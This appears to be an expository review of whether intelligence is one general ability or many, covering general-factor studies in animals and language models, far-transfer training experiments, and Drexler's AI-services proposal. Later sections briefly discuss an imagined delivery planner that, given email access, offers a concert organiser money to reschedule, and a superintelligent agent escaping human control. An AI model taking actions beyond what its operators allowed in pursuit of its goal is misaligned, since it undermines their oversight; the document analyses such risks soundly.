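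Burkart and colleagues were cautious about calling the factor general intelligence and proposed further tests of whether it is. Several critics went further. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a cognitive trait. Arden and Zietsch (2017) raise a similar objection in their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Thomson's model shows why they are right that positive correlations alone don't prove general intelligence. The link between mice's general factor and their working memory is better evidence because it suggests a mechanism, though it fits process overlap and a single ability equally well.

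Specialised skills can also come from general learning. Burkart and colleagues distinguish primary modules, which evolution built in, from secondary modules, which an animal learns with effort and practises until they become automatic. For example, some chimpanzees see a stick and immediately treat it as a possible tool. Chimpanzees from communities that don't use tools don't do this, although the two groups are genetically indistinguishable. A fast, automatic skill that works in only one domain may therefore belong to an animal that could have learned a different one. A better sign of general learning is that individuals or groups of the same species have different sets of skills.

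### Language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to large language models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of intelligence tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained them better than one. They called these factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The last is close to the skill of predicting text.

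*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that in one early study of language models, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the three were not independent. It also describes another early study, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which a factor they named "artificial general ability" accounted for 65.6% of the variance. A smaller factor covered reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

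Two other studies reached similar results with different tests. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component explained 75% of the variation across eight tests in Danish. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, and found a large general component and two smaller ones, for reasoning and programming. A general factor can therefore appear in systems trained only to predict, though the text they learned from covered many subjects.

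*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at above 0.76. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on tests in other fields nearly as well as on tests in the same field. These correlations are about twice the human figure of 0.33.

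Epoch combines benchmark scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale and estimates both from the scores. The scores it predicts are close to the real ones, which is evidence for a general factor. The index would exist even without a general factor, because the method assumes a single dimension.

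Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what the index's single number leaves out. The index then covered 39 benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. The second was on the borderline of what random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second component did relatively well at "agentic" tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions such as operating a computer, and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. This component was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

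Agentic tasks need more planning than answering questions does, so the second component may be weak evidence that planning is partly separate from other skills in language models. The component barely stands out from chance, and Balrog, a benchmark in which models play games, has a substantial weight on the general component. Epoch also estimated many missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look simpler than they are.

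The number of factors varies from study to study. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to the different models in each sample. One would expect the number to depend on the sample if a general factor describes a population rather than the nature of intelligence.

### One ability or many separate improvements

Epoch describes two worlds in which the benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and models improve at many things together because customers want them all and developers pay for the work. The deep world resembles the compact hypothesis about planning methods, and the contingent world resembles the ensemble hypothesis.

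Epoch sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch gives more weight to the fact that developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if every improvement spread to everything else. But Epoch concedes that the benefits of such training might spread widely anyway, and that a company might still buy the data to gain a small advantage in one market.

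A better test would use an ability that no developer has tried to improve. If models' scores on it rose along with their general capability, that would favour the deep world. Epoch suggests this test but notes that outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for those models. Chess is an imperfect candidate, but several leading models still play like casual players after large gains in mathematics and programming, which is some evidence for the contingent world.

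### Limits of the samples

Much of the correlation between language models' abilities may come from differences in the models' size and age. A large, recent model was usually trained with more computing power and data than a small, old one, so it would do better on almost any test even if the abilities tested were unrelated. Epoch AI gives this as a reason why benchmarks that cover many years of models correlate so highly.

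How much this matters depends on how closely each ability follows size. In Burnell and colleagues' data, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.73 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with size. Among models of equal size, the correlation between them would be

(0.73 − 0.70²) ÷ (1 − 0.70²) = 0.47.

If each ability correlated at 0.85 with size, the correlation between abilities after controlling for size would be only 0.03, and nearly all of the apparent general factor would reflect size. Ilić and Gignac found that size explained about 25% of the variation in their general factor, which suggests a weaker effect. But newer models also benefit from better data and training methods, which improve along with size.

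The models are also less independent than people in a psychology study. Developers train them on much of the same text, copy one another's methods and often adapt one model into several others, so a hundred models may provide little more information about how minds can vary than a few dozen would. If they all learned mathematics and programming from similar mixtures of text, the two abilities could go together in all of them even if neither depends on the other.

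The samples also leave out specialist systems, which can change the result. Suppose three general models score 20, 40 and 60 on a chess test and exactly the same on a test of protein structure. The correlation between the tests is 1. If we add a chess program that scores 100 on chess and 0 on protein structure, and a protein program with the opposite scores, the correlation falls to −0.69. Epoch's component analysis included only models with scores on at least eight benchmarks, and neither Stockfish nor AlphaFold could take eight tests designed for language models. That rule is sensible for comparing language models, but it excludes the systems that would show whether an agent can be strong in one ability and weak in another.

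The correlations are useful within the population that produced them. A new language model that does well at mathematics will probably do well at programming too, whichever explanation of the general factor is correct. But the correlations are a poor guide to a machine of another design. People with long arms usually have long legs because the same growth process produces both, but an engineer can build a robot with long arms and no legs.

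## Whether training in one domain improves performance in others

In an experiment, unlike in a correlational study, researchers can train one skill and then measure others. If they randomly assign some children to chess lessons, and those children then improve more at mathematics than the rest, the lessons probably caused the difference.

In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) distinguish near transfer between closely related domains, such as algebra and geometry, from far transfer between loosely related ones, such as algebra and Chinese. The compact hypothesis predicts far transfer from any training that improves the shared method, while the ensemble hypothesis predicts little.

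Far transfer, in which practising one skill improves a very different one, is good evidence that the two skills share something trainable. Its absence is weaker evidence that they share nothing, because two mental skills could both depend on an ability that practice doesn't improve. Height, for example, helps at both basketball and volleyball, but practising basketball doesn't make people taller.

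### Chess, music and working memory

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. This could be because chess makes people cleverer or because clever people are more likely to take it up. To find out, Sala and Gobet combined the results of experiments that gave children and young adolescents chess lessons, music lessons or working-memory training and then tested their other abilities. Children who learned chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, enough to move a child from the middle of a class to about the 63rd percentile.

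The measured benefit of chess lessons depends on what the other children were doing. A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one takes up another new activity. Suppose children who learn chess gain 6 points on a mathematics test, children in ordinary lessons gain 2, and children who join a pottery club gain 5. If the standard deviation is 12 points, chess seems to add 0.33 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons but only 0.08 compared with pottery. Most of the apparent benefit would then come from the excitement of a new activity or from expecting to improve. Real studies show a similar pattern.

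| Training and what it might improve | All studies | Passive controls | Active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: other abilities | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music: other abilities | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory: other abilities | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory: other memory tasks | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Near transfer hardly depends on the type of control group, but far transfer almost disappears when the control group is active. Gobet and Sala later combined 14 meta-analyses with nearly 22,000 participants, including adults and video game players. Far transfer averaged 0.12 before corrections. It fell to 0.00 when they included only studies with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They also found no real differences between types of training after allowing for chance.

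Researchers disagree about whether the type of control group matters. Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups, but Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far. The second objection is good because near transfer is about the same with either type of group, so including it would hide a difference in far transfer. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control group. A laboratory in Padua reported medium to large benefits from memory training in older adults, but its control groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. In another study of the same training, the control group did a demanding visual search task, and the researchers found no far transfer.

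Gobet and Sala call the overall conclusion "crystal-clear", but not everyone agrees. *Training Willpower* reports that four of 16 meta-analyses found significant far transfer. *Cognitive enrichment through art* points out that only a third of the studies in Sala and Gobet's music analysis were randomised trials of learning an instrument. A later meta-analysis by Román-Caballero and colleagues focused on children learning instruments and found a benefit, with an effect size of 0.26. Literacy and short-term memory improved, but general intelligence and mathematics did not.

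The most serious challenge to the view that training rarely improves other skills comes from a randomised trial with children aged six and seven. Berger, Fehr and colleagues built working-memory training into ordinary school lessons (*The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, 2025). The children's working memory improved substantially, and so did their geometry, fluid intelligence and self-control. The gains outside memory took about a year to become fully visible. Excitement about a new activity is a poor explanation for this pattern, because it should fade over that time.

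Mutualism would predict a slow effect. If each ability contributes a third of its strength to the other, as in the earlier example, training that raises working memory by 0.44 standard deviations should eventually raise another ability by about 0.15. Sala and Gobet's estimate with active controls is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.15, so an effect of that size is just within the interval. But if abilities take a year to influence one another, studies that test people soon after training would miss most of the effect. One trial is weaker evidence than hundreds of samples, but it is a good reason to run longer studies.

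When training in one task improves another, the two tasks often seem to need some of the same processes. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026) found that six sessions of memory training improved children's exact calculation, which requires holding intermediate results in mind, but not their estimation. This result is tentative because each group had only about 30 children. *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* (2026) found that older adults who trained only working memory got better at remembering regular tasks, such as taking medicine after breakfast. Those who also practised other kinds of mental control got better at remembering one-off and timed tasks too.

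Learning chess may do little to improve other skills because much of chess skill is knowledge specific to the game. A master recognises tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, but this knowledge doesn't apply to a subject like algebra.

### Language models trained on games

Researchers can train one copy of an AI model and leave an identical copy unchanged, which they can't do with a child. A model also has no excitement or expectations to control for. But it can score higher on a test for reasons that have little to do with the trained skill, such as learning to write out its reasoning or to put its answer in the format the marking program requires.

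In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text, on two simple games. In Snake, the model steered a snake towards apples on a 10 × 10 board while avoiding a rival snake. In Rotation, it judged whether an object had been rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. The researchers then tested the model on mathematics problems with pictures.

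After training on both games, the model's average on three mathematics tests rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. A version of the same model that other researchers had trained on mathematics scored 50.1%. The model was also trained on Snake alone, with several variations as controls.

| Training | Mathematics | Arithmetic about pictured blocks | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Full Snake training | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
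| Rewards for matching random moves | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| No hints about how to reason | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Imitating example answers | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

Rewarding the model for matching random moves works much like an active control group, because the model still sees the game and practises answering. This produced almost no benefit, so the gains from the full training depended on learning from the correct moves. But the full training also included written hints, such as advice to find the nearest apple by calculating distances. Without the hints, the gain in mathematics shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3. The model may have learned some of its mathematical habits from the hints and practised them in Snake. The large gain on tasks with pictured blocks remained without the hints, so it probably came more from the game.

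The model also improved at some Atari games it had never practised. Its total score across seven games rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of the extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man. It got no better at Pong, and its score at Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play text-only games against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. The games were noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation over resources. They then tested the model on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. The table gives average scores for five starting models. "Base" marks a model that its developers had not yet trained to follow instructions.

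| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

Training against an opponent that moved at random failed, while training against a fixed language model helped at first and then stalled once the learner found ways to exploit it. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to copy 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score to only 39.7. The same training lowered the score of the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason.

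Liu and colleagues also trained separate copies of the model on single games and had them compete at new ones. At Pig Dice, a game of chance, the copy trained on poker won 91.7% of its games against the other two copies, and the copy trained on negotiation won 1.1%. Poker and Pig Dice both require weighing probabilities, so this looks like near transfer. *Stratagem* (2026), a follow-up to SPIRAL, compares training on one game with training on several. Training on several games gave the best results on six of nine tests, which resembles the advantage of broader training in the study of older adults.

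### Models trained on mathematics or forecasting

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models trained to reason about mathematics and found that most failed to carry their gains over to other domains. To find out why, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, while another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

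| Tests | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both made the model much better at mathematics, but imitation more than halved its average score on the tests in the last row. So the effect of mathematics training on other skills depends on the method as well as the subject. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already gives, while imitation pushes it to write like another model.

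Huan and colleagues propose that imitation disturbs the model's internal representations more than reinforcement learning does. Their measurements support this for mathematics, where the representations moved by 19.2 units after imitation and 8.5 after reinforcement learning. But on the tests of conversation and common sense, the shifts were nearly equal, at 38.2 and 36.9, even though one copy had got much worse and the other had improved. The size of the disturbance therefore can't fully explain the difference in performance.

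Much of the gain in the second row comes from one test of planning. The base model scored 10.7% on that test, and mathematics training with reinforcement learning raised this to 65.4%. The standard version of the test uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so a model that guessed should score far more than 10.7%. The base model probably often failed to give a recognisable answer, so some of the gain may have come from learning to give one rather than from planning better. Without the planning test, the average gain in that row falls from 20.8 points to 9.5 after reinforcement learning, and from 15.1 to 0.9 after imitation.

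Forecasting is closer to the skill in Bostrom's definition. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to generate about 50,000 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They trained Qwen3-8B on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, teaching it to give an answer and a probability that the answer was right. On 302 questions about later events, drawn from different news sources, the trained model matched much larger models.

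The model also became better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge, science and general reasoning. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. This is far transfer of a useful skill, but it doesn't require any new knowledge of those subjects. Chandak and colleagues gave each forecast a score of 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer was right and −*q*² if it was wrong, where *q* is the stated probability. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure. Its average score is

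0.6 × (1 − 0.1²) − 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.27.

If the model learns to say 60%, its average score rises to 0.36 without any more correct answers. A model that is overconfident in every domain can make this correction once and benefit in all of them.

Training also failed to transfer between two much more similar tasks. Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final training included both kinds. To answer an open-ended question, the model has to think of what might happen, while a yes-or-no question names an event and the model has to estimate how likely it is. These may be partly separate skills, even though both count as prediction.

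### New skills and hidden ones

Before these experiments, the models had been trained on an enormous amount of text, including mathematics. Training on games might have created a reasoning skill that also works in mathematics, or taught the models to use mathematical skills they already had.

SPIRAL's results suggest that much of the gain was of the second kind. Base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason gained 2 points or less. Qwen3-4B-Base was also surprisingly bad at the games before training. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, it won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, while a program that chose moves at random won 24.5%. At Pig Dice it won 0.2%. After training on noughts and crosses, poker or negotiation alone, it won about 98% at Pig Dice. An ordinary instruction-following model without SPIRAL's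 training won 97.6%. The base model probably had trouble taking part in a game at all, and training on any of the three could fix that, since it is hard to believe that each one taught nearly everything there is to know about Pig Dice.

Liu and colleagues offer evidence that training on games gave a model a new skill that it also used in mathematics. They used a language model to look for patterns of reasoning in the trained model's games and mathematics solutions. Working through cases one at a time appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Both patterns became more common during training, as mathematics scores rose. But the textbooks in the model's earlier training data already contained examples of working through cases, so the games may only have made the model do so more often.

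Testing a model many times before and after training would help to show whether training gave it a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. If an untrained model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises the rate from 5% to 60% makes an existing ability more reliable. If the untrained model never succeeded in thousands of attempts and the trained one often did, that would be better evidence of a new ability.

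In either case, the transfer depended on earlier training in other subjects, which AlphaZero's networks lacked. A network that learned Snake from scratch couldn't read a geometry question. These experiments show that skills can support one another in a system that is already broad, but not that more training would make a narrow system broad.

### Mathematics and chess

General and specialist systems have also competed more directly, with results that varied by subject. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People first translated the problems into formal language. The two systems solved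 four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model. The two years' problems differed in difficulty, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the general systems clearly needed less help.

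Google DeepMind had given Gemini extra training in proofs, a collection of good solutions and some general hints about how to approach olympiad problems, so its result was not simply transfer from other subjects. The specialised systems also relied on language models. The comparison still shows that one system can reach a specialist's level in a difficult domain without being limited to it.

In chess, specialized engines are still far ahead of language models. If several leading language models play like a casual player rated about 1,200, and the best engines are rated near 3,600, then by the standard Elo formula these models would score about one point in every million games against the engines. This is only a rough estimate because the ratings come from different pools of players.

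Lack of practice probably explains part of the gap. In 2024 another group at Google DeepMind trained a transformer on ten million chess games whose positions Stockfish had evaluated. The model had 270 million parameters, far fewer than most language models, and did not search ahead, yet it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. A transformer can therefore play very strong chess if someone trains it to. Developers have more reason to train a general model in mathematics, which is useful in science and programming, than in chess, where free engines already beat everyone.

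Speed explains much of the remaining gap between language models and chess engines. A language model that wrote out its analysis of ten positions a second would need about 19 months to cover the 500 million that Stockfish can examine in one second. Slowness hurts a general model less in olympiad mathematics, because a proof usually fits on a few pages and finding it depends more on a good idea than on checking millions of possibilities.

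A language model can make up for its weaker chess by running an engine such as Stockfish and copying its moves. The combined system would play as well as Stockfish and could still hold a conversation, but nearly all of its chess skill would be in the engine.

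## What kinds of agent minds are possible

Engineers can combine abilities in many ways besides connecting a language model to a chess engine. For example, a system may predict events in many domains but plan in only one. The table gives a real or imagined system for each combination. The first column lists systems that only predict, such as the weather model AIFS.

| | No planning | Narrow planning | Broad planning |
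|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow prediction | AIFS | Stockfish | A domain-independent planner |
| Broad prediction | A language model trained only to predict text | An imagined delivery planner that forecasts all kinds of events but chooses only van routes | A person |

Planning means comparing predicted results, so an agent can't plan in a domain where it has no predictions. Even a domain-independent planner needs predictions, which it gets from the user's descriptions of the domain. But an agent can easily make predictions in more domains than it can plan in.

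### Which kinds would last

AIFS and Stockfish exist, and neither further training nor a connection to a broader system makes them any less narrow.

The domain-independent planner also exists, but writing descriptions by hand is slow, so its users have a reason to let a language model write them. The combined system would be broad at both prediction and planning, though a mistake in a description could still ruin a plan.

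A broad predictor is easy to turn into a simple planner. Suppose it predicts that someone has a 90% chance of reaching a meeting on time by train, 80% by car and 70% by bus. A short program that collects these predictions and picks the option with the best chance is already choosing actions by their predicted results. Longer plans are harder because the number of possible sequences of actions grows quickly. The planner also needs to predict what each action would cause. For example, patients who take a helpful drug may often die because doctors give it to the sickest people, and a planner that relied only on this pattern would reject the drug. Developers still have a commercial reason to make broad predictors plan, because customers want finished work as well as forecasts.

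The imagined delivery planner knows about storms, strikes and football crowds, but only chooses routes. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler (2019) argues that combining wide knowledge with a narrow task is practical. Wide knowledge can improve a system's work on a narrow task such as translation.

But this kind of system is easy to broaden. The delivery planner already has a wide model of the world and a goal that many outside events affect, so it lacks only a wider range of actions. If its operators let it send emails to book ferries, it could also email a concert organiser and offer money to change the concert's date. It stays narrow only while its operators restrict what it can do, and they would also have to consider what it could achieve through its choice of routes.

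People can predict and plan across many subjects, but specialised systems are better suited to tasks that are repeated often. A company whose general model answers the same kind of question a million times can save money by training a smaller model to answer only that kind. The general model still exists, so this adds narrow systems without reducing the number of broad ones.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

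A system with broad abilities can still be much better at some tasks than others. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, describes language models as "savant systems", with extreme abilities by human standards and serious weaknesses. They can write ten pages in seconds, but they invent facts and tend to agree with whatever the user believes. She considers them general intelligences because they combine material from different subjects and senses, but not "strict AGI", her term for a system that would behave just like a normal person on cognitive tasks.

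Schneider argues that AI could become superintelligent without ever being strict AGI, since developers have no reason to weaken a system's best abilities to make it more humanlike. Suppose a system scores 0.2, 2 and 5 on three abilities, where 1 is the human level, and each new version doubles all three scores. After three versions it scores 1.6, 16 and 40. It now exceeds people on all three abilities, but its mix of abilities was never humanlike, so anyone waiting for a humanlike AI as a warning would not have received one.

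Some of the weaknesses she lists belong to models from 2024 or earlier and may disappear, but her argument depends only on models' abilities being uneven. Leading models that can do olympiad mathematics but play chess like casual players still fit it.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes a savant system as one with at least one ability above the human standard and some below it. A pocket calculator would fit that description. Schneider evidently means something broader, since she contrasts chatbots with "calculator-like" intelligence.

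Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who also point out that many autistic people object to the word "savant", use the term "strange intelligence" instead and contrast it with the "familiar intelligence" of a typical human. A system can be more or less familiar in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's in most respects, and they consider AI stranger than either.

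One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is a program that classifies images. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program labels it completely wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with critics who take such errors as proof that these programs understand nothing. They cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. They also compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

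Neither one bizarre mistake nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether a system is generally intelligent. It also matters whether the system can discover and correct its own mistakes, as a person can by checking a suspected optical illusion with a ruler.

### Whether one scale can rank them

To give every system a single score for intelligence, someone has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each matters, measure performance and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nobody can do this without arbitrary choices. Two methods that are about equally plausible will give the same system very different scores.

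Making out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that vision belongs in the same measure of intelligence as solving verbal puzzles. A measure that leaves vision out ignores a large part of human thought. Basing the weights on what people do well isn't neutral either, since it favours people over dolphins, which are far better at echolocation. Legg and Hutter's weights don't favour human tasks, but they depend on the choice of reference machine.

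A defender of rough rankings could reply that a scale can be useful without being the only correct one. Economists can measure inflation with different baskets of goods, and if most prices double, any sensible basket will show a large rise. Some comparisons of intelligence are just as robust. Suppose system A scores 9, 8 and 7 on three abilities and system B scores 3, 2 and 8. A has the higher weighted average unless the third ability gets at least six sevenths of the total weight. But whether a specialist ranks above a generalist can easily depend on the weights.

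Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept a robust comparison when they write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric". They also say that a single scale loses much information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, which implies that it loses less when the correlations are strong.

Among language models, the correlations are fairly strong. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which means that knowing a model's result on one test reduces the typical error in predicting its result on another by about 32%. Poirier and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.185 in animals, which reduces the error by less than 2%. A rough ranking is therefore useful for comparing language models, much less useful for animals, and misleading for a group that includes Stockfish. Even among language models, an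 overall score can hide the ability that matters, so a bank that wants to know whether a system could break into its computers should test that directly.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that AI with uneven abilities is much more likely than AI that outperforms people at virtually everything. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and artificial minds have different designs. Their argument against a single scale doesn't support this forecast, because a system that beats people at every task ranks above them however the tasks are weighted. A different design is a reason to expect different strengths, but the system in the doubling example had different strengths and still overtook people at everything.

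### General capability from narrow services

Drexler proposes a way to get general capability without building a general agent. In what he calls comprehensive AI services, each service does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a part. He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile covering one region. If a task falls into a gap between tiles, a service that develops new services can fill the gap, though this takes some time and training. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general agent could.

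The collection needs a way to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services by lists of numbers and looking for the closest match. Suppose the first number stands for translation and the second for law, and a task has the list (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.6 for a translation service at (1, 0) and 0.96 for a contract service at (0.8, 0.6), so the task goes to the contract service. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, and Drexler cites a method that can find 100 close matches among more than ten million lists in milliseconds.

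He argues that specialisation has lasting advantages. A company's chemists and accountants can train at the same time because neither subject depends much on the other. He also cites a translation network containing thousands of small "expert" networks, in which a managing component routed each fragment of a sentence to a few experts. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of language without being assigned them. But they learned together as parts of one network, so the example shows that division of labour can arise inside an integrated system. It is weaker evidence that separately built services would work as well.

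*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Richard Ngo, 2019) argues that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He accepts that a general AI might have modules, but objects to requiring people to specify or understand what each one does, since systems that learn their own internal organisation often perform better. He adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system.

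In an invented example of a task that crosses domains, a medicine comes in two forms. One costs £4 a dose to make and must be shipped frozen, which costs another £5. The other costs £6 to make and £1 to ship. A service that only minimises production costs chooses the frozen form, for a total of £9, while a planner that considers both stages chooses the other, for £7. The planner needs four prices and no chemistry, which supports Drexler's view that the knowledge needed to manage specialists overlaps only slightly with the specialists' own.

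Larger problems can support Ngo's view. Ten services with ten options each allow ten billion combinations. A coordinator can compare the 100 options separately if the choices don't affect one another, but otherwise it has to judge which combinations are worth considering, and that may take broad knowledge of the world. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how closely real tasks depend on one another.

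Developments since 2019 give each side some support. Drexler wrote that it was hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Language models that translate, program and discuss law have made that much easier to imagine. But companies give these models separate tools and train them further for particular jobs, as Drexler would expect.

Even if AI develops mainly as a collection of services, the collection may become a broad planner. Each service belongs among the narrow systems in the table, but a coordinator that sets their tasks and combines their results makes the whole system a broad planner. Ngo expects companies to remove people from the process when their involvement only slows it down, for example when a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The system might then pursue an open-ended goal such as maximising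 shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects someone to build general agents unless others actively prevent it.

Drexler and Schneider both raise the possibility that services might also form a larger system that nobody planned. Suppose one shop's program always charges 10% more than a rival, and the rival's program always charges 1% less than the shop. Each round of changes multiplies the price by 1.1 × 0.99 = 1.089, so after 50 rounds it is about 70 times as high, even though neither program was designed to reach a high price. This pair of programs is still far from an agent that makes plans, and the idea that services could become such an agent by accident remains speculative.

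### Realists and pluralists about risk

Oldenburg and colleagues connect disagreements about AI risk to two views of what intelligence is. Realists think a single universal process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that systems can be compared by how closely they approach it. Pluralists think intelligence takes the form of many processes, that each makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that no common standard applies to all of them.

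The same results can therefore support opposite conclusions. When larger language models improve steadily on many tests, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at their own tests. When a model fails at long-term planning, realists tend to see a missing component that engineers can add, and pluralists see a sign that the model works fundamentally differently from a person.

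They also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 90% and then to 99%, its chance of completing the task rises from about one in a million to 12% and then 82%. Pluralists can fairly say that the underlying skill improved gradually and that the pass-or-fail test produced the jump. But for someone who needs all 20 steps done, or fears that a system will do them, the jump in what the system can accomplish is real.

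Realists tend to worry most about one superintelligent agent that pursues its goal across every domain and escapes human control. They look for control methods that work in every setting, and favour regulating systems by their general capabilities. Pluralists worry more about many systems that each cause harm in a particular setting, such as biased software in criminal courts or tools that spread misinformation. They favour separate rules for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example because it classifies risks by how people use a system, although the Act also has rules for general-purpose models.

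The two kinds of risk call for different precautions even when the average harm is the same. Suppose 100 hospitals use unrelated diagnostic programs, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. On average one fails each year, and there is almost no chance that all fail together. If the hospitals instead use the same general model, with a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects every copy, the average is still one failure a year, but most years have none and about one year in a hundred has 100 at once. Local inspections and repairs suit the separate programs, while hospitals that share a model need a backup that doesn't depend on it.

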